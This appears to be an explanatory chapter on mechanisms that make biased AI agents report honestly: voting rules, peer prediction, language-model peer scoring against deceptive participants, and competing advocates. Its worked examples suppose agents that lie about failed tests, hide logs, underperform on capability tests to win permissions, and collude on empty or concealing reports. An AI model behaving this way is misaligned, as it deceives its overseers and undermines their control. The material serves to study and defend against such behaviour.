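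The launch agent's claim matters only if both other tests passed, because otherwise the cautious agents will vote against release whatever it says. If both passed, the launch agent wants to release even if its own test failed. An honest report of a failed test would stop the release and a false "passed" would get it through, so the agent does better by lying. A majority rule would not help, because the two cautious agents are a majority and the same reasoning applies. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) uses a jury version of this example to explain a result from Coughlan (2000). In Coughlan's model, members take a non-binding straw poll before the vote. If they would all want the same decision once they knew all the evidence, they can share everything under any rule. If their preferences differ and everyone knows how, no rule guarantees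 full sharing.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen then make each member's preference private, and here the voting rule does matter. Suppose each agent is equally likely to be eager, like the launch agent, or cautious. The app is equally likely to be sound or faulty, each test is right 80 percent of the time, and every wrong decision is equally bad. The table shows what happens when an eager agent whose test failed claims that it passed, while the others report honestly.

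| The other two agents | Probability | Unanimity needed to release | Majority needed to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious, both tests passed | 4% | The lie secures a release it wants | The lie secures a release it wants |
| One cautious and one eager, both tests passed | 8% | The lie secures a release it wants | No effect, because the two eager agents release anyway |
| Both eager, both tests failed | 13% | No effect, because it votes against release | The lie causes a release it does not want |

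In all other cases, the lie changes nothing. Under unanimity, lying helps the agent 12 percent of the time and never hurts it, because it can still vote to block a release if the others' reports turn out badly. Under majority rule, lying helps 4 percent of the time and hurts 13 percent of the time, so the agent tells the truth. The same calculation gives symmetric results for a cautious agent that is tempted to hide a passed test. With tests this accurate, everyone is honest under majority rule if the chance that any other agent is cautious is between about 36 and 64 percent.

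Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that unanimity can support full sharing only if everyone knows that all members always want the same decision given the same evidence. They also note that asking members to declare their biases before a debate works against full sharing, which is the opposite of the advice for Alice and Bob. Once Bob knew Alice's stake, she could make herself credible by sending a costly report. A committee member can't do this, and is honest only because a lie might mislead others who want the same thing it does.

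In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) find that when members can discuss in any form before voting, every voting rule short of unanimity has the same set of possible equilibrium outcomes. Members can settle the decision during the discussion and then all vote for it, so no single member can change the result by voting differently. Under unanimity, the set of possible outcomes is smaller because one member's vote can change the result. Committees that require different majorities may still behave differently in practice, since the finding covers only which outcomes are possible. They also mention a laboratory test of Coughlan's model, in which voters revealed much of their information before voting but less than the theory predicted.

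A majority rule will not make an agent honest if the agent is rewarded only for shipping. Such an agent wants release whatever the evidence, so it has no reason to fear misleading the others into one. Before relying on the vote, the firm has to make the agent bear some of the loss from a bad launch.

Many firms will still want every reviewer to approve a risky release, and they can keep that veto if they ask for logs instead of claims. When everyone knows that each agent has a log, a cautious agent can vote against any release with a missing log, so the launch agent gains nothing by hiding its failed test. A cautious agent has no reason to hide a passed test, because it can block the release with its own vote. Under majority rule, it might hide a passed test because two eager agents could outvote it, and the others would then have to guess whether a missing log recorded a failure or a pass.

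## Rewarding an agent by comparing its report with other agents' reports

Asking for logs works only if logs exist, and rewarding accurate forecasts works only if someone eventually learns the outcome. Neither method can settle whether the app's code is well built, because no single log or later event would show it. The manager can still ask several agents and compare their reports.

Rewarding agents for agreeing with each other doesn't reward honesty. Suppose half of all apps are well built, and a reviewing agent gets a good impression of a well-built app 85 percent of the time and of a badly built one 45 percent of the time. An agent with a bad impression should still expect a 54 percent chance that a second agent has a good one. If it earns a point for matching the second agent's report, it will say "good" despite its own bad impression.

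Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) solved this problem in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* with a method they called peer prediction, and the numbers above are theirs. The firm uses each agent's report to forecast what another agent will say, then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. If the agent reports "good", the firm forecasts a 71 percent chance that the other agent will say "good". If it reports "bad", the forecast is 54 percent. An agent expects the best score when the forecast matches its own belief, so it reports what it saw. Under the logarithmic score, with natural logarithms, an agent with a bad impression expects to lose 0.69 points by reporting it and 0.76 by claiming a good one.

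Honesty is an equilibrium here, meaning each agent does best to be honest if the others are. But the firm has to know the 50, 85 and 45 percent in advance. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, also from 2004, avoids this by asking each agent for its own answer and for a prediction of how common each answer will be. It rewards answers that turn out more common than the group predicted. An agent with a bad impression expects more bad impressions than an agent with a good one does, so it expects its true answer to be more common than the group predicts. But Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) point out in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that honesty is certain to be an equilibrium of Prelec's method only with infinitely many agents.

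### Making honesty pay when aims are unknown

The idea that related private information makes honesty enforceable predates peer prediction. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) studies a seller who does not know what bidders would pay. If the bidders know something about each other, a well-designed auction can earn the seller as much on average as full knowledge would. Each bid comes with a side bet on the other bids. The bet breaks even on average for an honest bidder but loses money for one that pretends to value the object less, because that bidder's beliefs about the others differ from those the bet was designed for.

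Bergemann and colleagues apply this to AI agents whose aims and abilities the designer does not know. An agent's "type" describes what it wants, can do and knows. The designer announces how reports will affect rewards and permitted actions, and the agents then report their types. An agent can hide a log, or hide an ability by doing badly on a test, but it can't fake either.

When a firm sets permissions by test results, a model may have reason to hide what it can do. More capable models have no such reason if they are also less biased, because the firm gives them more freedom. If they are more biased, the firm would want to restrict them more, so they would pose as weaker models. Bergemann and colleagues show that the firm can then do no better than to offer every model the same permissions.

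With two agents, the firm can also use what each believes about the other. In their example, adapted to the release case, half of all apps are sound. Each agent tests the app on a different phone. A sound app passes on both phones, and a faulty one fails on exactly one, with either phone equally likely. An agent is type H if its test passed and type L if its test failed. Each agent then approves or blocks the release and gains 1 point by approving. The manager wants both to approve if both tests passed, and both to block otherwise.

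A type H agent believes that the other is H with probability 2/3. A type L agent is certain that the other is H. If $\beta$ is the belief that goes with an agent's report, the quadratic score is

$$q=2\beta(\text{other's report})-\beta(H)^2-\beta(L)^2.$$

| Agent reports | Score if the other reports H | Score if the other reports L | Expected score for a true H | Expected score for a true L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
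| H | 7/9 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 7/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |

The last two columns assume that the other agent is honest. Either type then gains 2/9 by telling the truth.

The firm also has to offset the point that each agent gains by approving. Bergemann and colleagues subtract that point from the agent's reward and add an unlimited penalty for any action other than the assigned one. The subtraction works like Boutilier's compensation rule, but the firm does not need to know each agent's stake beforehand. Each agent reports its stake as part of its type, and the peer score penalizes misreporting the type.

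Suppose the firm leaves the point in place and relies on the score alone, multiplied by a scale $\Lambda$. A type L agent earns $\Lambda$ by telling the truth, since both agents then block the release. If it claims to be H, both approve and it earns $7\Lambda/9+1$. Honesty is at least as good only if

$$\tfrac29\Lambda\ge 1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \Lambda\ge 4.5.$$

The scale $\Lambda$ the firm needs depends on how closely the agents' information is related. If an agent's test result changes its forecast of the other's report by $d$, lying lowers its expected score by $2d^2\Lambda$. Here $d$ is 1/3, but if it were 0.01, the firm would need a scale above 5,000 to outweigh the same stake of 1 point.

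### What the firm has to know and be able to pay

Bergemann and colleagues assume that rewards can be as large as necessary and cost the firm nothing. That is reasonable for points in a training run, though a larger number in a prompt may not motivate a model more. It is less reasonable for a contractor's agent that must pay real money for a bad score. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) notes an earlier finding that Crémer and McLean's result fails if bidders are risk-averse or can lose only a limited amount.

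The firm also has to know what each type believes about the other agents, and no two types can have the same beliefs. Suppose one launch agent gains 1 point from a release and another gains 3, but both have the same beliefs about the defect agent. No score based on the defect agent's report can distinguish them. The agent with the larger stake can claim to have the smaller one, and the firm will cancel only 1 of its 3 points. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) showed how much Crémer and McLean's result depends on such assumptions about beliefs.

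Miller and his co-authors suggest asking agents for their general beliefs before they see the app, so the firm can use them in its forecasts. This helps when an agent disagrees with the firm about how common good apps are, but not when the agent has separate information about what the other agent will say. For example, an agent that knows the other agent dislikes a certain programming style has a reason to criticize that style even if it sees nothing wrong with it.

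### Coordinating on empty reports

Even when all these assumptions hold, honesty is only one of the equilibria. In the two-phone example, suppose the firm has cancelled the stakes, one agent always reports H, and the other always reports L. The agent that reports L earns 1 and would earn 7/9 by switching to H. The agent that reports H earns 1/9 and would lose 1 by switching to L. Neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, and the manager never releases an app.

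Under honesty, an agent is type H three quarters of the time, so it earns an average of

$$\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac59+\tfrac14\cdot1=\tfrac23.$$

The agent that always reports L therefore earns 1 instead of 2/3. Its partner's average falls from 2/3 to 1/9, so the partner would prefer honest reporting, but it can't bring that about by changing only its own reports.

In another uninformative equilibrium, each agent ignores its test and reports H at random with probability 5/6. Either report then earns 2/3 on average, the same as honest reporting. Running the test takes effort and choosing at random takes almost none, so the agents would be better off not testing.

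Miller and his co-authors' example is worse still. If every agent always says "good", each loses 0.34 points, whereas honest agents lose 0.63 on average, so they all gain by agreeing to say nothing useful. Miller and his co-authors suggest waiting until the reports are in and then choosing at random whom to compare each agent with, but that doesn't help when everyone says the same thing. They also suggest charging each agent the score of another agent whose payment it can't influence. The payments then add up to zero, so the group can't make money by colluding, although its members can still collude to avoid the work.

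Later mechanisms are designed to pay agents more in the honest equilibrium than in any other. Kong and colleagues achieved this for reports with two possible values, such as "pass" and "fail", by carefully choosing the scoring rule and modifying the payments. Their proof assumes that the firm knows the probabilities, that an agent who gets one result then considers it more likely that others got it too, and that the two results are not equally common.

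In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), agents take turns revising a shared forecast, as they do under a market scoring rule, but the firm scores each revision against a later agent's report instead of the outcome. If everyone repeats the same forecast, every agent after the first earns zero because nobody has improved it. Repeating the forecast is still an equilibrium, but agents earn less in it than in the honest one. The paper's guarantee covers informational substitutes, such as two noisy tests for the same fault.

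Agents could also agree to say "fail" whenever they mean "pass" and the reverse. This is harder to discourage, because their reports would be just as closely related as honest ones. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, in a large class of mechanisms designed without knowledge of the probabilities, none can reward honesty strictly more than every such relabelling. It also gives a mechanism that rewards honesty as much as any relabelling and more than any other equilibrium in which all agents use the same strategy. Relabelling is probably less dangerous than empty reports, because relabelled reports still contain the information and a few questions with known answers would reveal the code.

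Agents may not find an equilibrium even if it pays them the most. Kong and colleagues describe an experiment by Gao and others in which online workers only had to report a signal they had been shown. The workers were honest more often when they received a flat fee than when they received peer-prediction payments. They had seen the payments, but nobody had told them that honesty was an equilibrium, so a firm that explained this might get better results. With AI agents, it therefore makes sense to test the payment rule on questions with known answers before using it on questions whose answers are unknown.

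### When disagreement reveals the agents' biases

Agents can also reveal their biases through what they do. Suppose two agents each set the app's release share in one region. The best share, $\omega$, is the same in both regions. Both agents know $\omega$, but the manager does not. Each agent's target is $\omega$ plus its own bias, and its loss is the squared distance between its choice and that target. If $\omega$ is 0.40 and the biases are 0.12 and −0.12, the agents choose 0.52 and 0.28.

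Bergemann and colleagues give each agent an added reward that depends only on the difference between the two choices. When the biases are always equal and opposite, their rule amounts to a penalty on the squared difference. With a penalty of 4.5 times the squared difference, the agents choose 0.412 and 0.388, so each one's error falls from 0.12 to 0.012. Each agent still wants to be near its own ideal, but because the biases offset each other, a larger penalty brings both choices closer to the correct share, 0.40. There is only one equilibrium, so the agents can't settle on an arbitrary share.

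The manager doesn't need to know how large the biases are, because it can infer this from the difference between the choices. But it must know how one bias depends on the other. If the second agent's bias were always twice as large as the first's and in the opposite direction, the rule would have to penalize the second agent roughly twice as heavily.

Suppose the biases are 0.12 and 0.04, but the manager uses the penalty for opposite biases. The agents choose 0.484 and 0.476, which differ by only 0.008 but are both about 0.08 too high. Agents with biases of 0.04 and −0.04 would choose 0.404 and 0.396, which also differ by 0.008. The manager can infer only the difference in biases from the difference in choices, and so can't distinguish these cases without knowing how the biases are linked. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how best to design such rewards when the biases can vary independently.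 Until someone solves that, a manager should not treat close agreement under such a penalty as evidence that the agents are right.

### Peer prediction with language models

Peer prediction needs someone to supply the probability of one answer given another. For free-form text, nobody can write these probabilities down, but a language model can estimate them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used this to evaluate and train models without correct answers. Several participant models answer a question. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer $A_t$ is, with and without having seen another participant's answer $A_s$. The participant that wrote $A_s$ then receives

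$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t).$$

The algorithm adds up these scores over all pairs of participants and all experts. In practice, the expert reads three earlier questions with answers from "Alice" and "Bob", then a new question with Alice's answer. The software calculates the probability that the expert would write Bob's actual answer next. It repeats this without Alice's answers and takes the difference between the two probabilities.

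This score gives agents no reward in the empty equilibria described above. If an agent always reports L, an expert that knows this can predict its report without help, so nobody is rewarded for predicting it. In the two-phone example, with logarithms to base 2, honest agents would score about 0.12 bits each on average, and agents that report at random would score zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher score. When prior beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts drawn from the same population.

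In the training experiment, the researchers first made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To restore its accuracy, they then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score. Four copies of the original model had written the answers, one of them under instructions to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy, and more of it than training on the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subject areas, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

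### Why a weaker expert can do better

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the score distinguished honest participants from deceptive ones as the size gap grew. When participants were 5 to 20 times the size of a model that judged their answers directly, its ratings were worse than random guessing. The peer score worked best with large gaps, including some of more than 100 times.

They explain this with the example of a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, so another person's testimony changes little. A weak juror has to rely on the testimony, so honest testimony helps a lot and false testimony does a lot of harm, which widens the difference between their scores.

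The table below gives the percentage of questions on which an honest participant scored higher than a deceptive copy of the same model. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Expert | SmolLM 360M | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 360M | 54 | 71 | 66 | 80 | 79 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 67 | 67 | 74 | 76 | 80 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58 | 69 | 73 | 75 | 77 | 79 |
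| Qwen2.5 3B | 65 | 50 | 62 | 54 | 44 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66 | 75 | 81 | 75 | 74 | 77 |
| Mistral 7B | 59 | 58 | 67 | 65 | 67 | 53 |

The columns are the participants, and M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters. The smallest expert did much better with larger participants than with participants of its own size, as the juror example suggests. But size does not explain every result. The Qwen expert with 3 billion parameters favoured the deceptive copy of the 7-billion Qwen model, while the 7-billion Qwen expert did well with participants of its own size and with all the smaller Qwen models. A designer should choose the expert by testing it on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues also recommend.

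Telling honest answers from deceptive ones is easier than telling right from wrong. The correlation between the peer score and whether an individual answer was correct was 0.19 with the half-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with the 7-billion-parameter one. A direct judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues say these correlations are low because they compare a continuous score with a yes-or-no label. That can explain only part of the result, because a score that separated right answers from wrong ones well would correlate far more strongly. Averaging over whole subjects gave correlations of 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method therefore seems better suited to problems that models reason through than to facts they must remember.

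### When agents make the same mistakes

A peer score rewards an answer for predicting other answers, whether or not those answers are true. If three agents copy a mistake from the same outdated manual, each agent's answer helps predict the other two. The answer of an honest agent that has read the current manual is harder to predict and less useful for predicting the others. Models with similar training data could also share errors without any intention to deceive.

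Qiu and colleagues tested a version of this by varying how many of four Llama participants were instructed to deceive. With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as expert, the honest participants scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but the deceptive ones scored higher when two or three were. With the much smaller SmolLM as expert, the honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed with three. Even then, a participant generally scored higher by answering honestly than by switching to deception while the others' answers stayed the same. This result is encouraging for training, where each model responds to its own reward, but a manager who ranks agents by their scores could still trust the wrong ones.

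The method doesn't rely entirely on honest answers resembling each other. Qiu and colleagues repeated the test with three honest and three deceptive participants from different model families, and small experts again did well. They also did well with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive. These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and none gave participants a stake that competed with the peer score. They show that the score can detect deception, but not how large the score must be to outweigh a bonus for shipping.

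A firm that uses peer scores should therefore choose agents with different training and sources, and keep them from seeing each other's reports. It should also mix in questions whose answers it knows. If the agents agree on a wrong answer to one of those, the firm should trust their agreement on the other questions less.

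## Choosing agents whose interests oppose each other

A firm can also choose agents whose interests oppose each other. If the launch agent hides a log because it would narrow the release, an agent that wants a narrow release has a reason to show it. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when such competition brings out checkable evidence. A sophisticated receiver that knows what evidence exists and what each party wants may not need competition, because it can treat silence as a sign of unfavorable evidence, which gives the parties a reason to disclose. A receiver that takes silence at face value does need competition, which works if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

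In the earlier example with logs of 80, 50 and 20 percent, a naive manager assumes 50 percent when the launch agent is silent, so the launch agent would hide the 20 percent log. If the defect agent wants a narrow release and has access to the same log, it will show it. The manager then gets every log that matters without having to infer anything from silence. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the general condition, from Milgrom and Roberts's work, that whatever the truth is, some agent must want it known. Adding more launch agents would not help to meet that condition.

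Firms can compete for the same customers without having opposite stakes in a fact. Ispano and Schwardmann (2016), in *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, studied firms selling to consumers who infer too little from silence, and found that neither competition nor the presence of more sophisticated consumers necessarily protects these buyers. The defect agent protects the naive manager only because it can show the launch agent's log and gains by doing so.

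### Two agents whose claims nobody can check

Without logs, a single biased agent can convey only an interval containing the true value, as Crawford and Sobel showed. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) let the decision-maker consult two experts in turn. Consulting both is always beneficial if they are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. One report from each never reveals everything, but a longer debate with rebuttals may.

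In theory, even two agents with the same bias can be useful if they report simultaneously. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, describe another observation by Krishna and Morgan, in which the receiver acts on the smaller report. Suppose two launch agents both know that the best release share is 0.40, and both want 0.52. If one reports 0.40, the other can't widen the release by reporting more and would narrow it by reporting less, so honesty is an equilibrium.

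But both agents could also report 0.52, as the language models that report the truth plus their bias would. If the manager believes the smaller report, both agents get exactly what they want.

Small errors in what the agents observe also undermine the rule, because exaggerating can then help an agent and never hurts it. Suppose each agent's reading is 0.02 too high or 0.02 too low, with equal probability, and one agent adds 0.04 to its reading. Three times out of four this changes nothing, because the other agent's report is no higher than the first agent's true reading. In the remaining case, the first agent's reading is low and the other's is high, so the exaggeration widens the release by 0.04.

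With opposite biases, simultaneous honesty requires very odd behaviour from the manager. Suppose the launch agent wants 0.12 more than the best share and the defect agent wants 0.12 less. The launch agent reports 0.41 and the defect agent 0.40. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, work out which responses deter lying:

- If the truth is 0.40, the launch agent has lied. It prefers any release between 0.40 and 0.64 to the honest result, so the manager must choose something outside that range.
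- If the truth is 0.41, the defect agent has lied, and the manager must avoid everything between 0.17 and 0.41.

The manager doesn't know which agent lied, so a disagreement of one percentage point has to lead to a release of at most 17 percent or at least 64 percent. A manager who suspected a rounding error would choose neither. Lu (2017) requires equilibria to survive a broad class of beliefs about errors in what the agents observe. Under that requirement, full revelation is impossible, and the agents convey only which interval the truth lies in, as a single agent does. A second agent can still help, and Lu's results favour agents with small and opposite biases.

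### Decisions with several parts

*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proved that two senders can generally reveal everything when a decision has several dimensions, however large the conflict of interest. Ambrus and Takahashi illustrate this with a policymaker who divides a budget between education, the military and healthcare. One analyst wants too much for education and the other too much for the military. The policymaker sets education spending from the report of the analyst who favours the military, and military spending from the report of the analyst who favours education. The rest goes to healthcare. Neither analyst can move money to their favoured item, so neither gains by lying. For AI agents, this means asking each one about the part of the decision in which it has no stake.

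The policymaker has to know the direction of each bias, and the two figures might add up to more than the budget. In this example, the policymaker can stay within budget by asking both analysts for both figures and spending the smaller figure on each item. An analyst that lies then gets no more for its favoured item than it would have by being honest. This is a version of Meyer and colleagues' min rule. If an analyst makes a small mistake, spending changes only a little, but Meyer and colleagues assume that nobody expects such mistakes. Analysts that do expect them have the same reason to exaggerate as the two launch agents.

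### Paying agents to look for evidence

In the cases so far, the agents already had their evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, studied whom to pay to find evidence when the payment can depend only on the final decision. Suppose one search might find a reason for a wide release, and another a reason for a narrow one. Each search costs an agent 1 point and succeeds half the time. The manager changes the existing plan only if exactly one search succeeds, because two successes cancel out.

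A neutral agent that earns a reward whenever the plan changes has a 50 percent chance of earning it after one search and the same chance after two, so no reward is large enough to make the second search worthwhile. The firm could instead hire two advocates and pay each only if the decision goes its way. Each has a 25 percent chance of winning, so a reward of 4 points covers the cost of its search. The firm expects to pay 2 points in total, which equals the cost of the two searches.

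A firm that can pay agents for their findings has less need to choose agents with opposing interests. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to such contracts and still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones and that the decision-maker prefers them. For example, an agent that already gains 4 points from a wide release would look for reasons to support one without extra pay.

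It would also hide any reason against one. In his 1998 model of arbitration, Shin found that a sophisticated arbitrator can do better by hearing two opposing parties than by running an equally informative investigation, because the arbitrator can put the burden of proof on the party more likely to have evidence. A naive manager can't do this. If the launch agent's search turns up double charges that nobody else is looking for, the manager would do better with a neutral investigator who is paid for each finding.

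Costs also determine how one advocate affects another. Kartik, Lee and Suen, whose work on fines for omission came up earlier, considered senders whose signals are independent once the truth is fixed. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) summarizes their results in three cases. When showing and hiding information are both free, one sender's disclosure does not depend on the other's. When the other sender discloses more, a sender discloses less if showing is costly and more if hiding is costly. A firm that adds advocates should therefore make disclosure cheap and penalize omissions, or each advocate may disclose less because it expects the other to disclose.

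Gentzkow and Kamenica found a condition under which competition can't make the outcome less informative than collusion would. In their model, senders start with no private information and choose which tests to run. The condition holds when every sender can run any test at no cost and link its results in any way to the others' results, because each sender can then add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away. It fails if the launch agent can test only on one phone and the defect agent only on another. The result also doesn't cover agents that already hold a private log.

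### When a mix of the agents' goals matches the user's

A single agent with the wrong goal can give a lot of advice without helping the user. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models a user who guesses a list of yes-or-no facts and an agent that knows them but wants as many "yes" guesses as possible. Suppose 30 of 100 features are ready to ship. The agent recommends all 30, plus 30 of the 70 that aren't ready. Each recommended feature has an even chance of being ready, so the user has no reason to overrule the agent. The user ends up right about 70 features, the same as if they had rejected everything. Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the facts are independent, the agent's best strategy never leaves the user better off than having no advice. When the facts are related, the user can gain, but by no more than 50 percent.

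Several misaligned agents can do much better than one. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, consider a user with payoff $u(a,y)$ from action $a$ when the truth is $y$, and agents with payoffs $U_i(a,y)$. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Their condition is that some weights $w_i\ge0$, adding up to 1, and some constant $c$ satisfy

$$\Big|\sum_i w_iU_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\Big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } a \text{ and } y.$$

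Suppose a weighted mix of the agents' goals matches the user's goal to within $\varepsilon$, and a perfectly aligned agent could tell the user which action is best. Then in every equilibrium, the user does at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than with that aligned agent. The user doesn't need to know the weights.

The proof relies on the fact that any agent could switch to telling the user everything. In equilibrium, no agent gains by switching, so the weighted mix of their payoffs doesn't rise either. That mix matches the user's payoff to within $\varepsilon$ both before and after the switch, so the user's payoff is already within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible, which is what full information would give.

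Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with a doctor who consults AI agents run by drug makers. Suppose there are two makers, and each agent values the patient's benefit plus a bonus of 0.30 if the doctor prescribes its maker's drug. The bonuses average 0.15 whichever drug the doctor chooses, so the average of the agents' goals equals the doctor's goal plus a constant. Now suppose the doctor can also prescribe no drug.

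| Prescription | Maker A's bonus | Maker B's bonus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Drug B | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average is no longer constant under any weights. The best possible match has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.075, so the guarantee allows the doctor to lose up to 0.15.

Suppose both agents know that a patient would get a benefit of 0.50 from either drug and 0.60 from no drug. The doctor normally prescribes something, and will choose between the drugs by checking allergies that the agents can't see. An agent that says nothing expects 0.50 plus half of 0.30, or 0.65, while one that reveals the evidence gets 0.60. Neither agent gains by revealing it, so the doctor prescribes a drug that leaves the patient worse off than no drug would. If the drugs' benefit were only 0.40, a silent agent would expect only 0.55, and each agent would do better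 by revealing the evidence.

The doctor may be able to get an agent to reveal the evidence by announcing a choice before acting on it. If the doctor is about to prescribe drug A, maker B's agent expects 0.50 from silence and 0.60 from revealing the evidence. But this fails if each maker also earns 0.15 from its rival's sales, perhaps because patients often switch drugs. Even the agent whose drug the doctor has rejected then expects 0.65 from silence.

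The condition also requires the agents to care about the patient. If they cared only about sales, the average of their goals would be the same for every patient and couldn't match the doctor's goal, which depends on the patient. So it isn't enough for two agents to want opposite fixed answers.

### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of agents' goals comes closer to a user's goal than any single agent's goal does. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini rated 1,000 ethical scenarios while playing an ordinary person, and those ratings served as the user's goal. The same model then rated the scenarios under 100 reworded versions of the prompt, which served as the misaligned agents. The best weighted mix had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single agent. In a second test, the user's goal was the average human rating of each film, and the best mix reduced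 the error by 71 percent. A simple average of the 100 agents did worse than the best single agent on films, so the weights matter. In a third test, mixtures of nine language models' answers to opinion polls came closer to individual people's answers than any single model's did.

These results are encouraging, but they measure average error. The theorem requires a close match for every action and every possible truth, and one bad mismatch, such as on "no drug", might barely change the average. Rewording a prompt also produces scattered errors, while a commercial stake biases them in one direction.

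For scattered errors, Collina and colleagues give a number of agents that is enough. If each agent's goal equals the user's on average, with independent errors, then $k$ agents satisfy the condition with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

$$k>\frac{\ln(2mn/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $m$ is the number of actions and $n$ the number of possible truths. With 3 actions, 10 truths, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this requires 355 agents. Fewer may do, but 355 copies of a model that share one bias would not.

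The researchers also simulated a version in which the user evaluates all the agents and then consults only the best one. The theorem holds here too, even if a perfectly aligned agent couldn't convey everything. The simulations used tables of payoffs for up to six agents, not conversations with language models. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical bound, though it sometimes equalled it. Going from one agent to two usually brought a significant improvement. About a quarter of the groups based on film ratings did better than their worst equilibrium when the agents took turns improving their offers.

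### Agents that ignore their rivals or know different things

In the model, each agent commits to a way of answering before it sees the evidence, and the user knows what each agent has committed to. Collina and colleagues compare this to deploying a language model with fixed weights. They acknowledge that cheap talk, in which agents make no commitment, may be a better model for agents that adapt over time.

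The agents must also respond to each other. Collina and colleagues give an example with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge earns 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's, so the condition holds. But suppose each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor always says "guilty", because a judge with no other information would convict. The defence lawyer says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, which is just credible enough to win an acquittal. The judge then earns 5/3 on average, the same as from convicting everyone, instead of the 2 earned by always reaching the correct verdict. A firm that tunes each agent without exposing it to the rival agents could get a similar result.

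All the agents in the model also share the same observations. The proof depends on this because any one of them has to be able to tell the user everything. If only maker A's agent has seen a trial in which drug A caused harm, maker B's agent would gain by revealing it but doesn't know about it.

For numerical evidence, Cao and Sun provide a separate argument. Two opposed advocates each hold their own pool of results and choose which to show. The receiver averages whatever appears, without allowing for the selection. Suppose the launch agent and the defect agent have each run 100 tests, of which 20 scored 9 and 80 scored 4, so the true average is 5. The launch agent shows its 20 nines and the defect agent its 80 fours. The manager's average is

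$$\frac{20\times9+80\times4}{100}=5,$$

which is correct even though both agents selected their evidence.

If the manager instead gave each agent half of the summary, the nines and fours would count equally and the average would be 6.5. So the manager has to give each test a fixed weight in advance, and an agent that withholds a test must lose that test's weight. Cao and Sun prove that with large pools and simple payoffs, this works even when each agent sees only its own results. Selection still makes the estimate less precise. In this example, their formula gives a variance 36 percent higher than with full disclosure.

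The method works here because the pools come from the same population, so the defect agent's fours can replace the fours that the launch agent hides. If only one agent has a log of double charges, no other evidence can replace it, so the firm has to give the opposing agent access to that log to bring it out.

### Finding a stake that all the agents share

Agents with opposite stakes in most decisions can still agree on what to hide. Akoz and Samsonov (2023) study agents that negotiate over what information a decision-maker will receive. If each agent favours a different action and gains only when the decision-maker takes it, they can't all benefit from hiding information, because doing so makes at least one agent's favoured action less likely. The drug makers can both benefit from hiding the evidence because neither favours "no drug".

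To look for such a gap, the firm can list every decision the manager might take, including those nobody has proposed, and write down each agent's bonus from each one. Suppose the launch agent gets 10 points if the app ships and the defect agent gets 10 if the manager holds it for repairs. The manager might also replace the test server because its results are unreliable, which would make both agents' work worthless and earn them nothing. The bonuses then total 10 for shipping, 10 for holding and 0 for replacing the server. If the agents otherwise share the firm's goal, the condition holds exactly when some set of weights on the agents' bonuses gives every decision the same total. No weights do so here, so the firm should expect both agents to keep quiet about problems with the server.

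The firm can then check whether the agents behave as the list predicts. It can put evidence of a server fault and an equally serious app fault where both agents will see it. The app fault would hurt only the launch agent. If the defect agent reports the app fault and neither agent reports the server fault, they probably share a stake in hiding it. If neither agent reports either fault, they may just lack a procedure for reporting.

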